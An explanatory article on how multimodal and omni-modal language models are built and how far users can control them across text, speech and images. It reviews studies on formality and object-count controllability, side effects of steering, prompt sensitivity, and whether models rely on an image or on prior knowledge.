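# Controllability and reliability of multimodal language models across text, speech and vision

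## How a multimodal model works and what it means to control one

A multimodal language model takes in or produces images, video or sound as well as text. One that handles text, vision and audio together is called "omni-modal". People use these models to ask questions about photographs and documents, to transcribe and translate speech, and to hold spoken conversations. Controllability is how far a user or developer can make a model do what they specify, and reliability is how dependably it does so. Both are already a problem for text-only models, and images and sound complicate it because the request, the evidence and the answer may each come in a different form.

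A user uploads a photograph of a market stall with a caption printed along its lower edge. She asks aloud for a two-sentence description in a calm voice and tells the model to ignore the caption. The reply may get the content wrong by describing melons on a stall that sells none. It may run to four sentences. It may use the wrong source by naming a town that appears only in the caption. The voice may be bright and hurried, or the answer may appear on the screen as a bulleted list when she expected speech. A reply can fail in one of these five ways and still get the other four right, so a single score for "following the instruction" doesn't show which parts of the request the model followed.

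The bright voice has several possible causes. The model may lack the capability to produce calm speech under any circumstances. Or it may produce calm speech in other conversations, but not when asked for it with the phrase "in a calm voice". That is a failure of controllability, the extent to which users can get the outputs they specify through a stated means of control (the formal counterpart in control theory is the set of outputs that some allowed input can reach). The phrase may also work in English but not in Polish, or when she types it but not when she speaks it. That is a failure of reliability, the consistency of a control across inputs, wordings, languages and modalities.

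A length control can work but be poorly calibrated, meaning that the output changes with the request without matching it. For example, a user might ask for two, four and six sentences and get three, five and seven. The definition of controllability includes the words "stated means" because a model that does not respond to a spoken phrase may still respond to a developer's written settings or to further training. A claim that a model is or is not controllable therefore has to name the means.

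### From photograph and voice to words

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the typical model into an encoder, a language model and a connector between them, with an optional generator for outputs other than text. The connector is also called an adapter or projector.

The encoder turns the raw image or sound into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the vision encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 patches, which a further step merges into 256. For sound, the system first computes a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the signal has at each pitch, at intervals of 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder then compresses this to about 12.5 vectors a second, each covering about 80 milliseconds, so a ten-second spoken request becomes roughly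 125 vectors. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a coarser audio encoder, in which each vector covers about 160 milliseconds.

The language model cannot use these vectors yet. It first converts every text token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of fixed length, and the adapter has to produce vectors that fit the same space. The adapter is often a very small network. According to Yin and colleagues, the adapter in Qwen-VL, an earlier image model, has about 0.08 billion parameters, compared with 1.9 billion for the encoder and 7.7 billion for the language model.

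Adapters differ in how much information they pass on. The simplest convert each vector separately and keep them all. Others, such as the Q-Former, use a fixed number of learned queries to extract a shorter summary. This saves computation, but *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 models, cites a warning from the designers of one alternative that such compression risks losing information. If the adapter drops the lettering on a price tag, rewording the request cannot recover it from the remaining vectors. InstructBLIP (2023) partly addresses this problem by feeding the user's written instruction into the Q-Former, so that the request affects what the adapter extracts.

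Some designs differ from this plan. Flamingo (2022) feeds image features into extra layers inside the language model, which can use them at each step of generating text. A few models have no separate encoder. Yin and colleagues describe Fuyu-8b, which projects image patches directly, and Google announced Gemma 4 12B as an "encoder-free" model, according to the reference list of *OmniVChat* (2026).

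In the common design, the vectors for the photograph, the spoken request and any text form one sequence, which makes the instruction about the caption difficult to follow. The caption is part of the photograph and passes through the same encoder as the melons. Special markers usually separate the user's turn from the model's, but the caption and the request both belong to the user's turn. The architecture does not label the request as an order and the caption as something to disregard, so the model must learn the difference in training.

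The language model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 250,000 tokens in the Qwen models. The system picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. It can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random draws are one reason the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

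The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because such products become tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For multimodal input *x<sub>m</sub>*, instruction *x<sub>u</sub>* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x_m, x_u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_m, x_u)$$

where *y<sub><t</sub>* stands for the tokens before position *t*. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. The measure lets an experimenter compare how strongly a model favours two candidate answers, say the one the photograph supports and the one the caption supports, even when the model would only ever print the first.

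### How speech and images come out

A language model can produce speech in much the same way it produces text if a codec, which is a learned compression scheme, first turns sound into tokens. The codec describes each short slice of sound with entries from several codebooks. The first entry gives a rough version of the sound, and the later ones correct the remaining error.

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes systems that generate text and speech in separate components. The Thinker generates the text of the reply. The Talker receives that text, along with the Thinker's internal representations of the conversation, and predicts speech tokens, which a small network converts into a waveform. The Talker also has its own system prompt, a standing instruction that specifies the target voice through a description or a sample recording. In the market-stall request, the Thinker determines the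 number of sentences, and the Talker has most of the influence over how calm the voice sounds. The speech can contain errors even when the text is correct. The Qwen team attributes skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers to the different rates at which text and speech tokens arrive. To reduce these faults, it changed how the Talker interleaves the two.

Multimodal models generate images in two main ways. In one, the language model predicts a sequence of image tokens defined by an image codec, and a decoder turns them into a picture. In the other, the language model passes a text description or a set of vectors to a separate generator, commonly a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *SonicBench* (2026) describes Ming-Omni as combining an audio decoder for speech with a dedicated module, Ming-Lite-Uni, for images. A separate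 generator can reliably follow a request for three apples only if the description or vectors it receives include that number.

### Cascades and end-to-end models

The older way to build a voice assistant, called a cascade, avoids audio vectors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the first ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply out. An end-to-end model takes in the audio directly.

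The choice between a cascade and an end-to-end model affects which requests can work. In a cascade, the transcript preserves the words "in a calm voice" but normally loses how the user sounded when she said them. A calm reply then depends on whether the system passes a suitable instruction to the speech synthesiser. But the language model receives text, the form in which it learned to follow instructions, and a developer can read the transcript to find where an error entered. An end-to-end model has access to tone, hesitation and background noise, but it has to recognise an instruction in a string of audio vectors.

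A similar cascade works for images, with a captioning model describing the picture and a text-only model working from the description. Yin and colleagues note that this conversion loses information, for example when a textual description of a video distorts spatial and temporal relations.

Current products mix the two approaches. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, processes incoming audio while it generates its own, and passes harder questions to a separate model. In the version for developers, the developer chooses this second model, which is a text model (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Requests can also get lost in the handover. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, some developers found that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it on.

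### Four means of control

Prompting changes only the input, which includes both the user's words and the system prompt that a developer writes in advance. It requires only the ability to send a request. OpenAI offers the system prompt as the way to set the tone, pace and style of GPT-Live-1. The effect of a prompt depends on how the model has learned to respond to such instructions.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It requires suitable examples and either the weights or a provider that offers training as a service. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with the desired responses. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which each example contains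 a multimodal input, an instruction and a target response, and training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the target. Developers may train the adapter alone, the language model, the encoder or everything at once, so two instruction-tuned models can differ a great deal in which parts changed.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. A weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices, *BA*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the number in *W*. Their small size limits the changes they can express, but is often enough for a modest shift in behaviour. Because *W* is unchanged, a developer can recover the original model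 by removing *BA*.

A rule applied during generation restricts the choice of the next token without changing the model's weights. In constrained decoding, software checks at each step which tokens would break a formal rule and sets their probability to zero. The developer needs control over the generation loop, or a provider that exposes the feature. Such a rule could end the description of the stall after the second sentence, although a careless version would count the full stop in "Dr." as the end of one. It could also guarantee that the answer is valid JSON, a format that other programs can read. It cannot ensure that the description is right about whether the stall sells melons, because the form of the text does not determine what the stall sells.

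The last way to control a model is to edit its activations, the intermediate vectors that each layer computes while the model runs. This requires the deepest access, because the experimenter must read and overwrite those vectors. Companies that sell a model through an interface do not normally allow this, which is one reason so much of the evidence on this kind of control comes from open models.

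Researchers usually read activations before they edit them, and the standard tool is a linear probe. To test whether a speech model detects agitation, they might play it a thousand agitated and a thousand calm recordings, save the activations from one layer, and train a simple classifier to label each recording from a weighted sum of its activations. If the classifier is right on recordings it was not trained on, the layer contains information that separates the two groups. That information may not be agitation itself. If all the agitated speakers were also louder, the probe may have picked up volume. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

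Researchers can test that further step by intervening with a steering vector. In one common method, they average the activations for examples with a trait and subtract the average for matched examples without it, which gives a direction *v*. During generation they replace an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, or they fix the component of *h* along *v* at a chosen value. If *v* is the average for calm replies minus the average for excited ones, a positive *α* should make the output calmer. Too large a value tends to make the whole output worse, so researchers have to check fluency and accuracy as well as the trait.

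### From text assistants to omni-modal systems

Developers built most of these models by extending a text model. LLaVA, which made visual instruction tuning popular in 2023, joined an existing image encoder, CLIP, to Vicuna, a language model that already followed written instructions. Its developers first aligned the image vectors with Vicuna's input space, then fine-tuned the model on instructions about pictures. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 appeared in the same year. Speech followed a similar path in 2023 and 2024 with models such as SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, while OpenAI's GPT-4o brought end-to-end voice to a mass-market product. Much of the ability to follow instructions came from the text model. The added training had to extend that ability to new inputs without damaging it, so developers often mix text-only conversations into the data.

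*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the Qwen team's September report, describes the same order. The developers start pretraining with a finished language model and keep it frozen while they train first the adapters and then the encoders. They then train all the weights on about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which text makes up the largest share.

Developers' documents describe the inputs and outputs of current systems. These documents include the Qwen and NVIDIA reports, Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, and OpenAI's model pages for *gpt-realtime-2* and *GPT-Live 1*.

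| System | Accepts | Produces | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech | *Qwen3.8-Omni* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Text, images, audio, video | Text | *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* |
| gemini-3.8-live | Text, audio, images or video at one frame a second | Text, audio, video of an avatar | Google Cloud |
| gpt-realtime-2 | Text, audio, images | Text, audio | OpenAI |
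| GPT-Live-1 | Text, audio | Text, audio | OpenAI |

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, gemini-3.8-live and gpt-realtime-2 could handle the whole market-stall request as the user made it. GPT-Live-1 would need another model to process the photograph, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni would need a speech synthesiser to speak the reply.

The controls over voice vary more than the table suggests. Google Cloud lists 30 prebuilt voices and an option to replicate a custom one. It also lists a feature that adapts the tone of the reply to the user's expression, which could conflict with a request for a calm voice from someone who sounds upset. The Qwen team advertises that users of Qwen3.5-Omni can control volume, speed and emotion by speaking, and can clone a voice from a sample. OpenAI deliberately limits GPT-Live in ChatGPT to a set of predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person.

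The Qwen team also reports in *Qwen3.8-Omni* that, before the final stage of training, spoken queries were still harder for the model than equivalent text queries, and that in long conversations it could switch languages unintentionally and become worse at following instructions. The final stage, reinforcement learning, therefore rewards consistency across input modalities as well as correct answers.

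## Measuring which outputs a user can obtain: text formality and object counts in images

Asking an image generator for three apples once does not show which other counts a user could obtain, or whether the same request would work in a different conversation. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to estimate both by sampling. Its definitions come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs, such as the angle of a steering wheel, change the behaviour of a system, such as a car. The team, most of whom work at Apple, tested small language models and text-to-image generators, the kind of component a multimodal model may use to produce pictures.

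### A dialogue as a control system

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation with a model as a series of states. The starting state *x*<sub>0</sub> is the text already in the conversation when the user makes her request. Each later state is the model's newest output, either text or an image. A control input *u* is anything a user or developer can adjust to change the next output. This could include a steering vector, but the experiments use only prompts. A readout *h* converts each output into the value of interest *y*, such as the number of apples that an object detector finds in an image. If *φ* stands for the model, then after *t* turns

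$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

The reachable set contains every value that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from one particular starting state:

$$R_t(x_0)=\{\,h(x_t) : \text{every input } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \text{ is in } \mathcal{U}\,\}$$

where *𝒰* is the set of allowed inputs.

The controllable set contains only the values a user can reach from every starting state. Suppose a user can get 1, 2, 3 or 4 apples in a new conversation; 2, 3, 4 or 5 after discussing recipes; and 2, 3 or 6 after discussing painting. The controllable set is then 2 and 3.

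A single unusual conversation could leave that set empty, so Cheng and colleagues also define the *α*-controllable set, a relaxed version containing every value reachable from at least a proportion 1 − *α* of starting states. With *α* = 0.1, a value must be reachable from at least 90 per cent of them. In the apple example, two of the three conversations can produce four apples, so four would be in the set only if *α* were at least one third.

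A classifier might give an attribute such as formality any score between 0 and 1, and a finite list of prompts cannot produce every score in that range. The procedure therefore also divides the range into bins and accepts any output within a tolerance *γ* of the target. Cheng and colleagues set *γ* to 0.1, which gives ten bins.

### How many samples are enough

Nobody can calculate a large model's reachable sets exactly, so the software estimates each one by drawing requests at random, running the dialogue from one starting state and recording every value it observes. If it stops too early, it may miss a value that the model can produce.

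If a value turns up with probability *p* or more, the chance that *m* independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *N* possible values, the chance of missing at least one such value is at most *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Keeping this below a chosen error *δ<sub>R</sub>* requires

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With this many samples, the estimate contains every value of probability *p* or more, with confidence of at least 1 − *δ<sub>R</sub>*. The formula applies regardless of how the model works, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate includes values rarer than *p*.

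To estimate the controllable set, the software repeats this for *k* randomly chosen starting states and keeps the values that appear in all *k* reachable sets. A value that is reachable from too few starting states has less than a (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of surviving. The number of starting states must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where *ε* limits the total weight of wrongly included values and *δ<sub>C</sub>* is the controllability error, the accepted chance of exceeding that limit because of an unlucky draw of starting states. Every one of the *k* reachable sets also has to be sound, so the overall confidence is at least (1 − *δ<sub>C</sub>*)(1 − *δ<sub>R</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

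Suppose a developer wants to know which of the 21 counts from 0 to 20 are controllable in an image generator. She chooses *p* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1, and 0.05 for both *ε* and *δ<sub>C</sub>*. The second formula gives 56.9, so she needs 57 starting prompts. If she allows a 5 per cent error for each reachable set, the first formula requires 118 images per prompt, but the confidence that all 57 sets are sound is only 0.95 to the power 57, or about 5 per cent. Cutting the error per set to 0.001 raises the requirement to 195 images per prompt, or 11,115 in total, and gives an overall confidence of about 90 per cent. This takes only 65 per cent more images because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the error. The paper's toolkit searches for the combination of the two errors that requires the fewest images for a chosen overall confidence.

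A *p* of 0.05 can be too high for an experiment with 21 counts. If the generator always produced the requested count and the developer spread her requests evenly, each count would appear with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, and the guarantee would cover none of them. Lowering *p* to 0.04 solves the problem but requires 244 images per prompt. Cheng and colleagues use 0.05 throughout, including in their experiment with these 21 counts.

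They also tested the first formula on Gemma3-4B, a small Google language model, using 10,000 of its scored responses as a stand-in for the true distribution and running the procedure 200 times. With the 104 samples that the formula required, the estimate contained the full target set in more than 95 per cent of runs, though about 40 samples would have been enough.

The estimated controllable set can omit values that belong to the relaxed set. Cheng and colleagues say that the estimate can err only by including too much, which is true, apart from sampling error, for values reachable from every starting state. But when *α* is 0.1, a count reachable from 95 per cent of starting prompts belongs to the relaxed set, and the chance that all 57 sampled prompts can produce it is about 5 per cent, so the procedure will usually discard it. Evidence that a model covers the whole range is therefore stronger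 than evidence that it does not.

The guarantees also apply only to the requests, starting prompts and readout that the developer chose. A model that never produces a certain number of objects from one template might do so from a longer description, and a different detector might count the objects in the same image differently.

### Formality in small language models

In the main text experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for a story with a formality drawn at random between 0 and 1. They used another model to write varied conversation openings as starting states. A neural classifier scored each reply. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the score, the target and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Each conversation could last up to five turns.

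Some conversations started with only the request, while others also included five examples scored for formality, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0 per cent to a sentence beginning "Kind sir" at 100 per cent. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns, and all of them tended towards formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, at 95 per cent confidence, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

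A model with full coverage can still respond to a request for 0.3 with a different score, so Cheng and colleagues report calibration separately, using three measures. Spearman's correlation tests whether higher requests produce higher scores, and Pearson's correlation tests whether the scores rise along a straight line. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the requested and measured values. When given examples, Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09. Gemma3-4B covered the same range but was less well calibrated.

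Feedback often pushed the formality scores past the target, even though the model received both the target and its last score. In one published conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65 per cent formality and came close after one correction. Its first attempt, "wow i'm so tired of this weather", scored 12.27, and its second, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24. When asked for 96.31 per cent, Qwen3-4B wrote an overlong first attempt and then slight variations on an order to proceed to a designated location. Every score shown was above 99.6. Repeated corrections barely reduced the gap of about 3 points, although it is within the experiment's tolerance of 10.

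In these transcripts, Qwen3-4B tended to copy the example closest to the requested score and change a few words. Its good result may therefore depend partly on having five examples spaced evenly along the scale.

Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, coverage kept rising with size, but calibration stopped improving somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model still had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for choosing scores at random. In these tests, adding five examples improved calibration more than using a larger model did.

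A model's results on one text attribute did not predict its results on another. When Cheng and colleagues asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, again with five examples, Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18 per cent and Qwen3-4B 7 per cent. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat", but it had perfect coverage and accuracy when asked for an odd or even number. SmolLM3-3B gave the right kind of number most of the time, but its accuracy varied with the conversation opening, and it did not qualify as controllable on this task under the procedure.

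In most of these experiments, the model always output its most probable token. Random sampling spread the outputs more widely and made calibration worse, but did not change the broad pattern. The paper includes no commercial language models, so it does not show how the leading current systems would perform.

### Count, position and saturation in generated images

For the object-count experiment, Cheng and colleagues used prompts such as "White background. 7 apples." They requested every count from 0 to 20 for 80 kinds of object and used an object detector to count the objects in each image. The best generator, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Two numbers drawn at random from this range differ by about 7 on average, so FLUX-s did considerably better than chance but was still often wrong by several objects.

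Its object counts had correlations above 0.9 with the requested counts. A high correlation can occur with a large error, since a generator that always drew four objects too many would have a perfect correlation and an error of 4. Accuracy also varied widely by object type. Some of the measured error may come from the detector, which has to separate overlapping objects. All the prompts began from an empty conversation, so the experiment does not test whether users can still control the count from other starting states.

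Position was harder to control. The prompts asked for an object in the centre or one of the four corners, and the software checked its position by dividing each image into a grid of nine areas. The generators placed objects in the centre most often, followed by the bottom corners and then the top ones, but they also often missed all five areas. FLUX-s placed objects in all five and was more accurate than the others, but it still often failed to follow the instruction.

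The clearest gap between coverage and calibration came from saturation, the intensity of an image's colours. Cheng and colleagues asked for saturation between 0 and 100 per cent. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The paper's main text describes saturation as uncontrollable, while its appendix describes these two generators as theoretically controllable. The appendix follows the formal definition, which requires only that some prompt produces each value. A generator that always produced 80 per cent saturation when asked for 20, and 20 when asked for 80, would meet that definition. A developer could work around this by recording which prompt gives which result, but a user who asked for the saturation she wanted would get the wrong image.

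Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how often people manage to get an image that a generator can certainly produce. They generated a target image with each of ten models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and asked people to recreate it by prompting the same model. Each person had five attempts. Other people rated 60 per cent of the results as unsatisfactory. (The paper's title uses "reachable" for what a person manages to obtain. In *GenCtrl*, the word covers any value that some allowed input produces, so what Vafa and colleagues call "producible" is closer to it.)

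Practice helped only a little. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When Vafa and colleagues rewrote the prompts using a method that had no access to the target image, they achieved more than half of the human improvement, so much of the apparent progress may come from having several tries. The users' wording was also only part of the problem. Judges thought that 54 per cent of first prompts described the target better than they described the image the model made from them.

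These results do not show that images are harder to control than text. Cheng and colleagues gave the language models feedback and, in some tests, examples, but gave the image generators only a single short prompt. The formality error of 0.09 and the counting error of 3.52 also come from different tasks, readouts and scales. Dividing each error by its range would put them on a common scale, but they would still measure different skills.

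### Changes the user did not ask for

The *GenCtrl* experiments measure one attribute at a time, so they can count a reply as successful even if it goes wrong in other ways. In its first response to the request for 96.31 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B solemnly restated the instructions instead of writing a story, but the classifier scored only the response's formality.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, address this by measuring several attributes of a rewritten text together. They score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and scale each score from 0 to 1. A text then becomes a point in a space with four dimensions. Let *z*<sub>0</sub> be the original text, *z*\* the point the user requested and *ẑ* the model's version. The steering error is the distance between *z*\* and *ẑ*. Chang and colleagues split it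 into a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty by 0.4 without changing its formality, but the model raises both by 0.3. Reading difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, so miscalibration is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the unwanted 0.3 change in formality divided by the total movement of about 0.42, or about 0.71. A user who checked only reading difficulty would see a reasonably good result.

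Chang and colleagues tested GPT models up to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Each model rewrote 64 texts towards 32 targets. To avoid testing only popular requests, they sampled combinations evenly, so "more formal but shorter" appeared as often as "more formal and longer". Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved, and the best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, still had a median side-effect score of 0.718.

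Some of these side effects follow a pattern. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. The model's median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. The two attributes often go together in ordinary writing, but the study measured them separately, using the length of words and sentences for difficulty and parts of speech for formality.

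More detailed prompts improved calibration but left side effects high. Generating several versions and keeping the best one worked better, which shows that the model can produce suitable texts but rarely does so on its first attempt. This method also takes a lot of computation, since each doubling of the number of versions reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

Training helped most. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Llama 3.1 8B for low steering error in a simpler task that involved only reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the untrained model achieved with the best of 128 attempts. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the untrained model's figure was lower partly because it copied the original text unchanged for 13 per cent of requests, which produced no side effects.

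Chang and colleagues also report that training almost removed the difference in side effects between requests that move the two attributes together and requests that move them apart. This was mostly because side effects got worse on the easier requests, where the score rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On the harder requests, the score fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Training made the model much better at hitting the requested value but did not solve the problem of unwanted changes. The framework could include attributes of images or speech, but Chang and colleagues tested it only on text.

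### Rewording a question about an image

The tests so far involve models that write text or draw images. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The researchers kept the image or video, the question and the choices the same and varied the instruction in 61 ways, including its format and position. They tested eight open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on three benchmarks. Accuracy changed by up to 15 per cent for certain prompts and models, whereas repeated runs of the open models on one benchmark varied by less than 0.3 percentage points.

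Some of the prompts change only how the instruction is written, for example by misspelling it. Others let the model reason or give it a misleading hint. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 61 prompts on the four-choice version of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images.

| Instruction | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-38B | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly with the letter | 45.8 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
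| The same, misspelt | 44.2 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| The same, in capitals | 44.7 | 59.1 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| Short request for the letter in a set format | 45.4 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Think step by step | 44.7 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Claim that C is usually the answer | 40.9 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.5 |

Misspellings and capitals changed accuracy by less than 2 points in these four models. The larger changes came from instructions that affected how the model answered. Asking GPT-4o for the same letter in different words raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, perhaps because the word "directly" had made it less likely to reason first. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if a new wording corrects fifty answers and spoils fifty others.

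Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps proprietary models but not open ones. The comparison is uneven because they adapted the prompts to each group. One version of the step-by-step instruction ends by telling the model to output only the answer's letter, which prevents it from writing out its reasoning.

They also find that the proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts overall, and attribute this to better instruction following. The results for one prompt, which tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, support that explanation. A model that follows this prompt should make more mistakes, so a drop in accuracy is a sign of control. On MVBench, a set of questions about videos, the prompt reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.2 to 19.6 per cent and GPT-4o's from 59.0 to 45.0, though the researchers tested these two models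 on only 100 videos. InternVL2.5-38B went from 70.8 to 70.5, and Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at 66.2.

The same reasoning applies to a prompt that tells the model to base its answer only on the question and the choices. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.2 per cent on MVBench with both this prompt and the ordinary instruction. The benchmark's questions are supposed to require several frames of the video, so following the prompt should have lowered the score. Either Qwen2-VL-7B continued to use the video, or it could answer many of the questions without it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires a paired test in which the picture and the model's prior knowledge support different answers.

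## When an image contradicts what the model already knows

If a model is shown a photograph of a horse with five legs and asked how many legs it has, the image supports five, while the model's prior knowledge, learned in training, supports four. With an ordinary photograph, both sources support the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model relied on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, used images like the five-legged horse to study why models so often answer from prior knowledge, and whether a user can instruct a model which source to rely on.

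Models don't always follow instructions about whether to rely on an image or on what they already know. In one example, a model told to consider only the image still gave the normal number of legs for an altered horse. The same model, told to ignore an image of a watermelon with a red rind, answered that the rind is red.

Li and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The perception hypothesis is that the altered detail is lost before the language model can use it, so the model has only its prior knowledge to rely on. The use hypothesis is that the detail reaches the language model, but the model has no consistent way to rely on it or set it aside. Developers need better image encoders if the perception hypothesis is right, but these would do little under the use hypothesis, which calls for training or some other means of control.

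The watermelon example is evidence against a purely perceptual account, because a model that had lost the rind's colour could not have reported it. But a model may retain the colour of a rind and still lose a detail such as a fifth leg.

### Redrawing the image from the model's activations

To find out whether the model keeps the altered detail, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the input image from the model's internal vectors. They froze the model's weights, showed it an image and saved the vectors that its last layer produced at the 256 image positions. A small trainable network, the connector, passed these vectors to an image generator called SANA. The researchers trained the connector and generator only on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so without information about a fifth leg, the generator should draw four. If it draws five, that information must have come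 from the model's vectors.

The altered animals came from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). There, five models correctly answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for every original image, but averaged only 25.11 per cent accuracy on the altered ones. The three models in the reconstruction test also gave almost no correct answers about the altered animals. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. Li and colleagues ran smaller tests for colour, size and weight, with 50 images each. The table shows how often, in per cent, people could read the altered attribute from the redrawn image.

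| Attribute | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 93.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Colour | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Size | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| Weight | 92 | 92 | 94 |

Automatic measures agreed with the human judges. For all three models, the redrawn animals were closer to the altered image than to the ordinary version. Fine texture came out poorly.

The model never uses the last layer's image vectors when it answers, because each layer takes its input from the layer below. This does not undermine the test, since anything that reaches the last layer must have passed through earlier ones, where the model could have used it. A more serious limit is that the connector has six layers of its own, so it may recover information that is present in a form the language model cannot easily use. The test is therefore good evidence that the number of legs survives in these three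 models, but weaker evidence about how easily they can use that number when they answer.

### One question under two instructions

The second part of the study measures control with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 items. Each item has an image, a question, an answer that fits the image and an answer that fits prior knowledge. The items cover colour (282), count (390), relative size (773), relative weight (67) and "spatial-temporal" questions (1,537), such as what surrounds a landmark. Li and colleagues took most of the material from existing benchmarks and generated some images themselves. Two people checked each item.

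One item pairs an image of the Eiffel Tower in a desert with a question about what surrounds the tower. The model receives this pair twice, once with the instruction "Consider only the image to answer the question" and once with "Ignore the image to answer the question". It should answer "desert" the first time and "cityscape" the second.

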